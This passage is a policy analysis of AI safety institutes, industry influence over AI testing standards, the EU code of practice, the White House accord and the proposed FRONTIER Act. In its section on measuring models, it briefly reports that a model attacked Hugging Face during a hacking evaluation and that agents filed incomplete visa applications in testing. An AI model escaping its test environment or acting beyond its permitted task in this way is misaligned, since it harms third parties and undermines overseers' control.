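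Congress could write CAISI into law, as several bills propose, and make it harder for a president to dismiss the director or hold back a report. CAISI would still depend on developers for access. A developer could supply only the version of a model with safeguards, two days before release, and the test would be poor even if the director were free to publish it.

In November, New York's governor launched a state testing programme with more than 80 scientists and computing power from a $500 million public-private partnership. The programme does not answer to the White House, but according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, it can study only what companies disclose publicly. A state law will soon require large developers to disclose more, but it will not give the state's scientists access to unreleased models. CAISI, with a far smaller budget, had already tested models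 that the New York programme cannot access.

Politicians can also push an institute to favour the industry, even when no developer threatens to leave. When the Department of Commerce turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to serve as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The government had similarly assigned the Atomic Energy Commission both to license reactors and to promote them. CAISI's conflict of duties is less serious because it licenses nothing, but its staff still have to judge the products of companies whose interests they represent abroad.

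The two pressures also don't reliably cancel out. Burns seems to have lost his job partly because politicians disliked a developer, but in the struggle over Mythos and Fable, the president listened to several business leaders and CAISI had little influence. A developer with that kind of access can let the institute test its model and then argue with the people who decide what happens to the results, so it doesn't need to withhold the model. If no report appears, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer refused to supply the model, the White House held the report back, or the institute had too few people to run the test.

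## How developers take part in writing AI standards

AI safety institutes also contribute to standards, which can matter more to a developer than a test because a single sentence in a standard can determine how every developer tests its models for years. An institute's findings about one model lose much of their value when the next model appears. Developers help write standards because they know how models behave and will have to follow the text. Their power over the result depends on when they enter the process and who makes the final decision.

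### From choosing a subject to applying the text

Suppose officials want a standard for testing whether a model can break into computer networks. Someone first has to choose that subject over others, such as whether models discriminate between job applicants. Someone then drafts a text that settles details such as how many attempts the model gets and whether testers use a version without safeguards. Other people comment on the draft, and a government body adopts the final text or companies sign it. An auditor or a regulator then has to interpret the text, since a phrase such as "adequate testing" means little until it is applied to a real model.

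Developers can influence which subjects officials take up by publishing their own safety policies before officials write any, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. An executive at an American think tank, interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, said that such announcements set the agenda for regulation. Another interviewee, from a European think tank, thought the period before a draft exists might be the most important, because it determines what the draft will look like.

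When drafting begins, a developer can propose the procedure its laboratory already follows. Complying with the standard then costs the developer almost nothing, while its competitors have to change their procedures. A former congressional staffer gave this as one reason large companies might support regulation. The developer's procedure could still be the best one available, since a laboratory that has run thousands of tests knows which kinds of tests go wrong.

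Companies have an advantage even in commenting, which is open to anyone, because they can pay people to study every page and can move the argument to technical details on which only they have data. The same staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. An interviewee in Britain added that a technical discussion can shut out groups with a stake in what is really a political choice. In testing, though, the details often matter most. A standard that gives a model one attempt at a break-in may miss an ability that 50 attempts would reveal, and engineers are the most likely to notice this.

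Developers also have some influence over how auditors interpret the standards if developers choose and pay those auditors. Experts told Wei and colleagues that auditors might have poor incentives, and that auditors speak at the same events as the people whose work they assess.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

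| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | An example the experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would help China win a race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Managing information | 9 | Not disclosing what data a model learned from |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to a famous executive |
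| Influence on the media | 7 | Paying for articles or co-hosting events |
| Obstructing procedure | 1 | Possibly delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 | Sending NIST many comments on its voluntary risk guidance |

The last two rows are the most relevant to standards, and only one interview supports each. That might be because the problem was small, or because these experts had spent more time watching legislators than standards committees.

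The counts show in how many interviews people treated a channel as important, but not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The researchers found people through professional lists, searches and referrals, so the sample was not random. The table may have prompted some answers, and nobody from a developer was there to dispute them. The researchers also set out to examine harmful influence, so their results cannot show how often companies improved a policy.

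Most of the interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, the danger that concerned Stigler. One of them, an economist, thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered to newcomers when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

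None of the experts suggested that companies were trying to capture policy by changing the institutions that govern AI, but they answered in early 2024, two and a half years before the White House invited six companies to set safety standards together.

Interviews are also a poor way to find out whether a company's input changed a particular text. A researcher would need the successive drafts and everyone's comments, and would have to rule out other explanations for each change. If a paragraph became weaker after a company complained, the reason might be the company's influence, the same complaint from academics, or an error in the original paragraph.

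### The American consortium and NIST's drafts

NIST held a public workshop in November 2023 to plan the US AI Safety Institute's research. It then set up a consortium in which developers, universities, civil-society groups and others could work on guidelines. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) reports that the consortium had more than 280 member organisations by June 2025. Members can supply evidence and argue about methods, but NIST decides what to publish.

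Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, attended the workshop. NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to have the other groups address civil society's concerns as well, because bias and discrimination also affect how people evaluate models. NIST did not act on her request, and it turned the society group into one on safety and security.

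Oduro's account shows how much depends on the choice of subject, because a member may be free to comment on every draft but never receive one about its main concern. It does not show that developers asked for the change. Oduro advocated for the subject that was dropped, and governments had their own reasons to prefer security. She points out that Britain also announced in 2025 that its institute would not focus on bias.

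NIST's published drafts give firmer evidence of how comments can affect a text. It released draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models in July 2024, and a second draft in January 2025 after receiving comments. The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. This approach makes it easier to defend letting anyone download a model. Companies that release their models this way had argued for it, but so had academics, including Sayash Kapoor, so the change is not clear evidence of industry influence.

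Developers could comment during this process, as could hundreds of other organisations, though developers probably had more staff to do so. NIST's guidance is not binding, so the agency was also freer than a regulator to reject comments without explanation. The arrangement became less balanced in June 2025, when the government made the renamed institute the industry's main point of contact. Oduro doubted that collaboration with academics and civil society could succeed after that.

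### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with further duties for the most powerful models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act states many of these duties in general terms and relies on a code of practice to describe how a company can meet them.

Companies had lobbied on the Act itself. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described attempts to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced, so that fewer models would qualify. Another said that 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023 were with industry.

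The Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code instead of developers. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the process, which began in September 2024. The chairs published three drafts, in November, December and March, and a final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

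Model providers nevertheless had separate access to the drafters. Article 56 of the Act allows the Commission's AI Office to invite providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil-society groups, academics and others "may support the process". Providers attended the general meetings and also had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office justified the workshops by saying that providers would have to apply the code, and it gave minutes to the other participants.

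Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, objected in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They complained that civil-society participants often had to submit questions through an online tool and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Minutes only partly remedy this, because someone who reads them later cannot correct a misleading answer before the drafters hear the next one.

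Civil-society groups also objected to changes in how the code treated discrimination. The December draft required providers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The March draft moved it to a list of risks to consider, and some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act joined the protests. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a process to identify other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This gave the critics part of what they wanted but left companies considerable room to decide that discrimination did not qualify.

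The March change suited providers because it gave them less to assess, but the sequence of drafts cannot show that the workshops caused it. The change may instead reflect some experts' view that discrimination arises mainly when someone uses a model for a particular purpose, such as hiring, and that other parts of the Act cover those uses. Outsiders could judge between these explanations if the Commission published a full record of who had asked for each change.

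Providers could also decide whether to sign the code. About two dozen companies had signed by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Refusing to sign the code has less effect than it would in a purely voluntary scheme, because Meta still has to meet the Act's duties and show in another way that it has done so. A company that signs can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards replace it.

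The code gained force on 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing these duties. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to give it access for that purpose, which neither the British nor the American institute can do. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are for breaking the Act, a company cannot avoid them by leaving the code.

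Developers therefore had privileged access to the drafting, but public authorities made the decision. The Commission and the member states assessed whether the code was adequate, and the Commission now judges whether a company has done enough. Its officials still depend on developers for much of their technical information, and a signatory that helped shape a vague phrase may be able to argue persuasively about its intended meaning.

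### The unpublished American testing framework

In the summer of 2026 the US government prepared another kind of standard, on how it would evaluate the most advanced models before release. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of 2 June had called for the standard, and that an earlier draft would have given the government much more time to review each model. Stan also cites an early July Financial Times report that officials were negotiating with companies over benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad.

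The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August, officials discussed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies.

It is hard to establish how much these companies had contributed. People familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. This is consistent with the report of negotiations in July, since officials could have discussed terms with the companies without showing them a text, but it is a reason not to assume that developers drafted the framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: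 White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the meeting as a review of the framework, which leaves open whether the companies could still change anything.

Their advantage over everyone else is clearer, because only a select group of companies would know the details. Semafor pointed out that a company the White House had not briefed would face a difficult choice about whether to join. The headline of *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy. A small developer cannot prepare for a benchmark it has never seen, so secrecy gives an advantage to any large competitor that has seen it, even if nobody intended this.

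Officials have a good reason to keep the exact test tasks secret, since a developer could train its model on the answers. That reason does not apply to how long a review takes or what happens when a model shows dangerous capabilities, yet the public cannot know these either. Outside engineers could criticise both without seeing the test questions.

CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no news of its publication had appeared by early December. Large developers had privileged access to it, though the government apparently decided what went into it. Each developer chooses whether to take part.

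### The White House accord

The accord that followed gives developers much more control over what a standard contains. On 29 September Trump met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) at the White House. They signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). Trump published it the same day, according to *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

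Each signatory promised four layers of control. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's note, describes them in order:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and prevents them from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
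3. An outside auditor assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audits and makes sure that managers act on them.

The companies also agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. This gives them more than a hearing or privileged access, because they decide the content of standards that will restrain them. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

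The layers of oversight could still do some good. An auditor may find a fault that the company's monitoring team missed, and a board committee that has read the audit will find it hard to claim later that it knew nothing. But the company appoints everyone involved, and an auditor can only check whether controls meet the relevant standard. If that standard is weak, a company can pass an honest audit with weak controls.

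Officials from the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to settle minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. So the auditors may start work a month before the companies have to settle the standards for judging those controls.

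The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. *EUA*, a report on the White House statement in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for the audits themselves. Unless someone else supplies an audit standard, the industry could therefore write both the standard for its controls and the one for checking them.

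The arrangement is fast, which matters when the technology changes every few months. The companies are due to have minimum standards four months after signing. The European code took more than nine months to draft, and the Commission could not enforce the underlying duties for another year.

Dessein's comparison of deferring with listening also gives the accord some support, provided the companies' interests are close to the public's. But the accord does not set the legal minimum that would make deference safer. Because all six companies must agree on a standard, they could easily choose one they already meet, much as the oil industry did with its drilling standards before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

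Such a standard may also affect companies that had no part in writing it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), another law firm's note, observes that voluntary commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If someone sued a small developer over harm its model had caused, a court might compare the developer's precautions with those the six had agreed to. A demanding standard could then protect the public or burden a small competitor, while a lax one could help a signatory defend itself by showing that it had followed normal industry practice.

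### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the companies signed the accord, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and senior officials from the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Trump said the Force would consult consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as the industry. However, the groups outside the industry do not take part in the meetings where the signatories set standards.

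The Force may put more pressure on developers than the accord does. When it started work in October, it told them to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering making incident reports compulsory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* describes one case he cited, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. He said officials had told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent it from happening again.

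Compulsory reports would let officials judge whether the industry's standards work without relying on companies' goodwill for evidence. Outside experts could not do the same if the reports stayed secret. Clayton also spoke of candid dialogue with companies and of not holding back their work, so his plans allow for a close relationship as well as a strict one.

Ferguson has a separate source of power in the FTC's investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that would protect them from competitors. That is one way the signatories might misuse their influence, but his warning would not stop them from agreeing on standards that are too weak.

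The accord's standards could also limit what the Force recommends. The Force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations are due in February 2027, just after the companies' deadline for minimum standards. If both meet their deadlines, the officials will have the industry's text before they finish their advice.

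## Which checks would suit an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute can misreport what a model can do, or write a standard that tests for the wrong thing. If a government also gives officials power over releases, they can block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. A developer can often prove a measurement error from its own records. It can seldom prove that a standard is too strict, because that depends partly on how much risk the public should accept. A mistaken release may be impossible to undo once attackers have used the model. A developer's right to object should therefore depend on what it is objecting to.

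### Measuring a model

Suppose the institute gives a model 20 break-in tasks and drafts a report saying that the model completed six. The developer reads the logs and finds that in two of the six the model had looked up the answer online. With a right to correct factual errors before publication, the developer could have the report fixed. If the developer had ten working days to reply, after which the institute could publish regardless, this would delay the report by about two weeks. The GAO similarly gives an agency time to comment on a draft, usually up to 30 days, and prints the comments in its report.

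However, the developer will tend to correct only errors that made the score too high. If the testers' software had also cut the model off too early in five other tasks, the true score might be higher, and the developer would have no reason to mention it. The institute should ask whether the developer's own tests gave a higher score, and penalize a false answer. It should also publish every change the developer requested, so that the two sides can't bargain privately over the wording.

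The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, contains a useful safeguard against such bargaining. It would license private organisations to assess the largest developers and require these assessors to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about the recommendations, but officials would already have the original report. The public would see less because the developer would redact the report before publishing it, though officials could ask for a review of any redactions that seemed too broad.

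Public comment suits the institute's methods better than its individual reports. Outsiders can point out that 20 tasks are too few, or that one attempt at each is not enough, without seeing the tasks. A round of comments takes months, so the institute could hold one each year rather than before every test.

A technical panel would help when the institute and the developer still disagree about whether a test was fair. It could examine the logs and order a second run. Its reviews would take up scarce experts' time and expose the developer's secrets to more people. The panel could also hear appeals after publication, but only about errors of fact, because otherwise a developer could dispute its score until its next model made the score irrelevant.

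Giving developers a veto over publication would do more damage than their existing power to withhold a model. They must decide whether to withhold a model before they know the results, but with a veto they could see the results first and suppress only the bad ones.

A developer's power to stop a test in progress is easier to defend, because the test itself can cause harm. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, during an evaluation of hacking skills. A developer that sees a model leaving its test environment should be able to stop the test at once, as long as it hands over the logs and lets the test resume when the environment is secure.

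### Writing a standard

Setting a standard involves judgements that can't be settled by checking a log, such as which risks to test for first. A developer can still correct facts, for example by pointing out that a draft relies on an obsolete tool, but publishing comments and replies would catch more problems. An academic may spot a loophole, and if a developer calls a test unworkable, a competitor may reply that it already runs the test.

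The main drawback of inviting comments is the staff time it takes, since a company can send a small office more technical material than it can handle. To save time, the institute could answer each distinct argument once, however many people made it, and record which comments led to which changes. The FRONTIER Act would require the Department of Commerce to use the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure for its rules. The department would have only 180 days to write the main ones, which is fast for a federal agency, though a new generation of models could appear in that time.

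Some of the most important standards will be the measurements themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, asks CAISI to work with developers, academics and others on ways to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a copy under the same title 16 days later, with often critical annotations by Khan (2026). She warns that "whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". She accepts that CAISI needs developers' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have others validate them and keep the final say over the text.

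A technical panel could do some of that validation. It might run a draft test on a model already known to be good at hacking to see whether the test detects the skill. This would catch a test that every model passes, but it would take time and require access to suitable models.

An appeal against a standard should cover procedure, such as a failure to consider important evidence. Developers and outside researchers could also have the right to request a revision when the technology changes, with a written answer due within, say, 60 days. A veto would not keep a standard up to date, because its holder could block a revision as easily as the original. If every large developer had a veto, the standard could be no stricter than the least willing developer would accept. The FRONTIER Act instead requires an annual review of its main rules, which takes officials some time but doesn't need anyone's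 consent.

### Deciding on release

Developers now decide when to release a model, so the main question is whether the government should be able to block a release. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the model. Anthropic published its plan eight days later. According to Khan, it would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

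OpenAI's plan also sets CAISI a deadline. If CAISI misses it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer can release the model without penalty. Without some such rule, a slow evaluator could keep a useful model off the market indefinitely. But as Khan points out, the requirement would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest. At England's Building Safety Regulator, the median decision eventually took more than three times the legal limit. Under OpenAI's rule, builders could have gone ahead without approval in more than half of those cases.

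A developer could also use up the evaluation period by supplying its model late or leaving out the version without safeguards. The period should therefore start only when the evaluator confirms that it has what it needs. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. If the evaluator missed the second deadline, the case could go to a named official, who would have to decide within a few days and publish the reasons.

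The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The procedure would work as follows:

1. The secretary warns the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
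2. The secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts no more than 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it after making a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in court, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

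This is a sensible way to appeal errors. The developer sees all the information the secretary relied on, so it can point out a misread test. A court generally cannot review the provisional order until a final one follows, so a mistaken order would delay a safe model by several weeks. That delay could harm the developer and people who would have benefited from the model, but suspending every order during an appeal would let the developer release the model before anyone had examined the evidence.

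The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers some protection from improvised decisions like the one on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, although officials could still restrict a model by giving a different reason.

The other checks add less at this stage. There is no time for public comment when a danger is imminent, and a developer veto would defeat the purpose of the order. A panel could advise the secretary within a few days and might catch a technical error before the order took effect. The bill requires the secretary to consult one official, a new under secretary for AI security, whom the secretary may overrule.

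A stronger objection to the bill is that it would make the government wait too long to act. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to make companies close known gaps in their precautions before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Under the draft, CAISI would have certified the private auditors that large developers had to hire, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Developers would not have had to follow their auditors' recommendations, according to Transformer. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills, and three members of each party introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay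 Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The new bill would make the recommendations harder to ignore, but they would still not be binding. After the developer says how it will respond, the verifier has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate, and the government receives that opinion. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier.

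A verifier would have a reason to be lenient, because the developer hires and pays it. But it can lose its licence if a model it has verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer didn't make. A cautious verifier might therefore recommend every precaution it could think of, since extra recommendations would do it no harm and an ignored one would protect its licence.

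Verifiers would also have to make a judgement well beyond auditing. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion in benefits but might contribute to an attack that killed 1,000 people. If the verifier valued each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the model would pass as long as the probability of the attack was below one in ten. Most people would probably reject that result. A public body should decide how much risk of mass death to accept, while private firms can check whether developers' safeguards work.

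Supporters prefer licensed verifiers partly because detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of the most advanced models, and praises it for not fixing technical standards in law. That is a good reason to let testing methods change, but they can change without the developer choosing the tester.

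The Federation of American Scientists' memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, so an auditor would have less reason to please a particular developer. But the fees are opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditor might be able to leave. Congress would have to make participation compulsory for the largest developers to make the arrangement reliable.

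Khan asks whether private auditors are necessary. Governments often license them when officials have too many assessments to handle, but there are only about five leading American developers. CAISI could assess those developers itself, which might be quicker to arrange and would avoid auditors who depend on the companies for income. But a White House able to halt CAISI's publications could also interfere with its audits. Private auditors would offer some protection against that if the law required developers to publish the auditors' reports.

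An evaluator could also work inside the company throughout the year. An auditor who visits twice a year sees mainly what the company has prepared, while an embedded evaluator might notice a problem during training, or in a model that the company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for this by requiring continuing assessment, including of internal use, and access to staff and systems. But daily contact would make it easy for evaluators to adopt the company's outlook, the danger that Kwak described among bank regulators. Someone outside the company should therefore employ them, read their reports and move them to another developer every year or two.

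State law complicates this. California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for advanced models. OpenAI would use these as the basis for a federal law that overrides state rules on the same risks. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including outside audits. Developers would have a year to commission their first federal compliance audit, and the separate duty to hire a verifier would begin up to a year after the first verifier with capacity received its licence. Khan warns of a gap between the end of state rules and the point when the federal system works. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving state audit rules in force until the federal audits begin.

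### Putting the American institute into law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, is more modest. It would give the American institute a permanent legal basis under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none in June. The bill would mostly let the centre continue what it already does, according to Transformer, and would commission a study of whether it should leave NIST or have more powers. Developers could still refuse a test. The bill's main benefit is that it would make the centre harder for a president to abolish.

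The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the current appropriation, according to Roll Call (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre will need about $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it, but Transformer's sources said a House spending rule had blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them.

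The centre would need specialists to answer comments, rerun disputed tests and meet deadlines. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that such people could easily earn more in private companies, and agreed that the centre needed more resources. If Congress gave developers rights of correction and appeal without paying for the staff to handle them, the centre would publish fewer evaluations.

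None of these bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no part of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, although Obernolte hoped for a combined vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by 1 December. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

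### Who should sit on a technical panel

A panel needs people who have built or tested advanced models, and many of them have worked for developers. Khan considers some movement between developers and CAISI almost unavoidable, and wants rules on recusal and on how soon people can move from one to the other. Shares matter as much as salaries, because an engineer who left a developer last year may still own a large stake in it. Members should sell such holdings or stay out of any case that could affect their value.

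Who should sit on the panel also depends on the question. In a dispute over one company's model, a rival's engineer may want the harshest result. When the panel discusses a standard for the whole industry, engineers from both companies may want a lenient one, and adding more engineers would not add an opposing interest. Current employees of developers could therefore give evidence in both cases but should not vote. The voting members could include former employees with no remaining financial ties to developers, academics, and specialists in network defence or disease control, who know what an attack would do. Academics should also disclose any company funding.

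The panel also needs a guaranteed meeting schedule. The United States already has a National AI Advisory Committee of outside experts, but FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reported in February that it had not met publicly since Trump took office. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had to meet at least four times a year, a small but useful protection. A new panel should also be able to call its own meetings, see the evidence and publish dissenting opinions. The FRONTIER Act provides for expert panels, but only to advise on granting and revoking verifiers' licences.

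One argument for reserving seats for developers' current technical staff is that they speak for their profession rather than for their employers. "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter on the pace of AI development signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, shows that many of them will take a public position on how their industry should behave. But OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, so it is weak evidence that their staff would contradict them, since an employee who wanted to please the company could have signed it. The endorsements don't show that the staff were following orders either, because the staff may have persuaded the companies.

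A better test would be a case where speaking out put someone's job at risk. Scientists in the wartime bomb project passed such a test when they opposed a bill that General Groves supported. But at Boeing, many employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. Employees of AI developers probably vary as much, and a seat on a panel would not protect them from dismissal. OpenAI's blueprint supports legal protection for whistleblowers, though Khan notes that it leaves terms such as "severe risk" undefined, which could make a retaliation case hard to win. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, presumably including employees, report a serious incident to the government in confidence.

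### How much control to give developers

Developers can argue that public procedures are too slow for their technology. A developer can change a test the day its engineers find a fault. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, officials could take six months to write the licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Several generations of models might come out in that time.

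They can also point to secrecy and expertise. Each outsider who handles an unreleased model gives thieves and foreign spies another person to target, and a published account of the model's weaknesses could help attackers. Most of the people who best understand the model already work for the company. Dessein's analysis suggests that letting the company decide could produce better rules than listening to its advice, if its interests are close enough to the public's.

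These arguments support giving developers' engineers a large part in designing tests and a quick way to correct them. They give less support to letting developers decide. Officials can move faster with more staff and fixed deadlines, and they can inspect models on the company's premises under security rules. Secrecy also makes it harder to find out how far a company's interests differ from the public's. Those interests are likely to differ most just before a release, when the company loses money and perhaps its lead with each week of delay, while other people would bear most of the harm from an attack.

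Developers also disagree about how much control they should have. OpenAI and Anthropic give opposite answers on whether the government should be able to block a release, so a legislature that wanted to defer to the industry would first have to choose between their positions.
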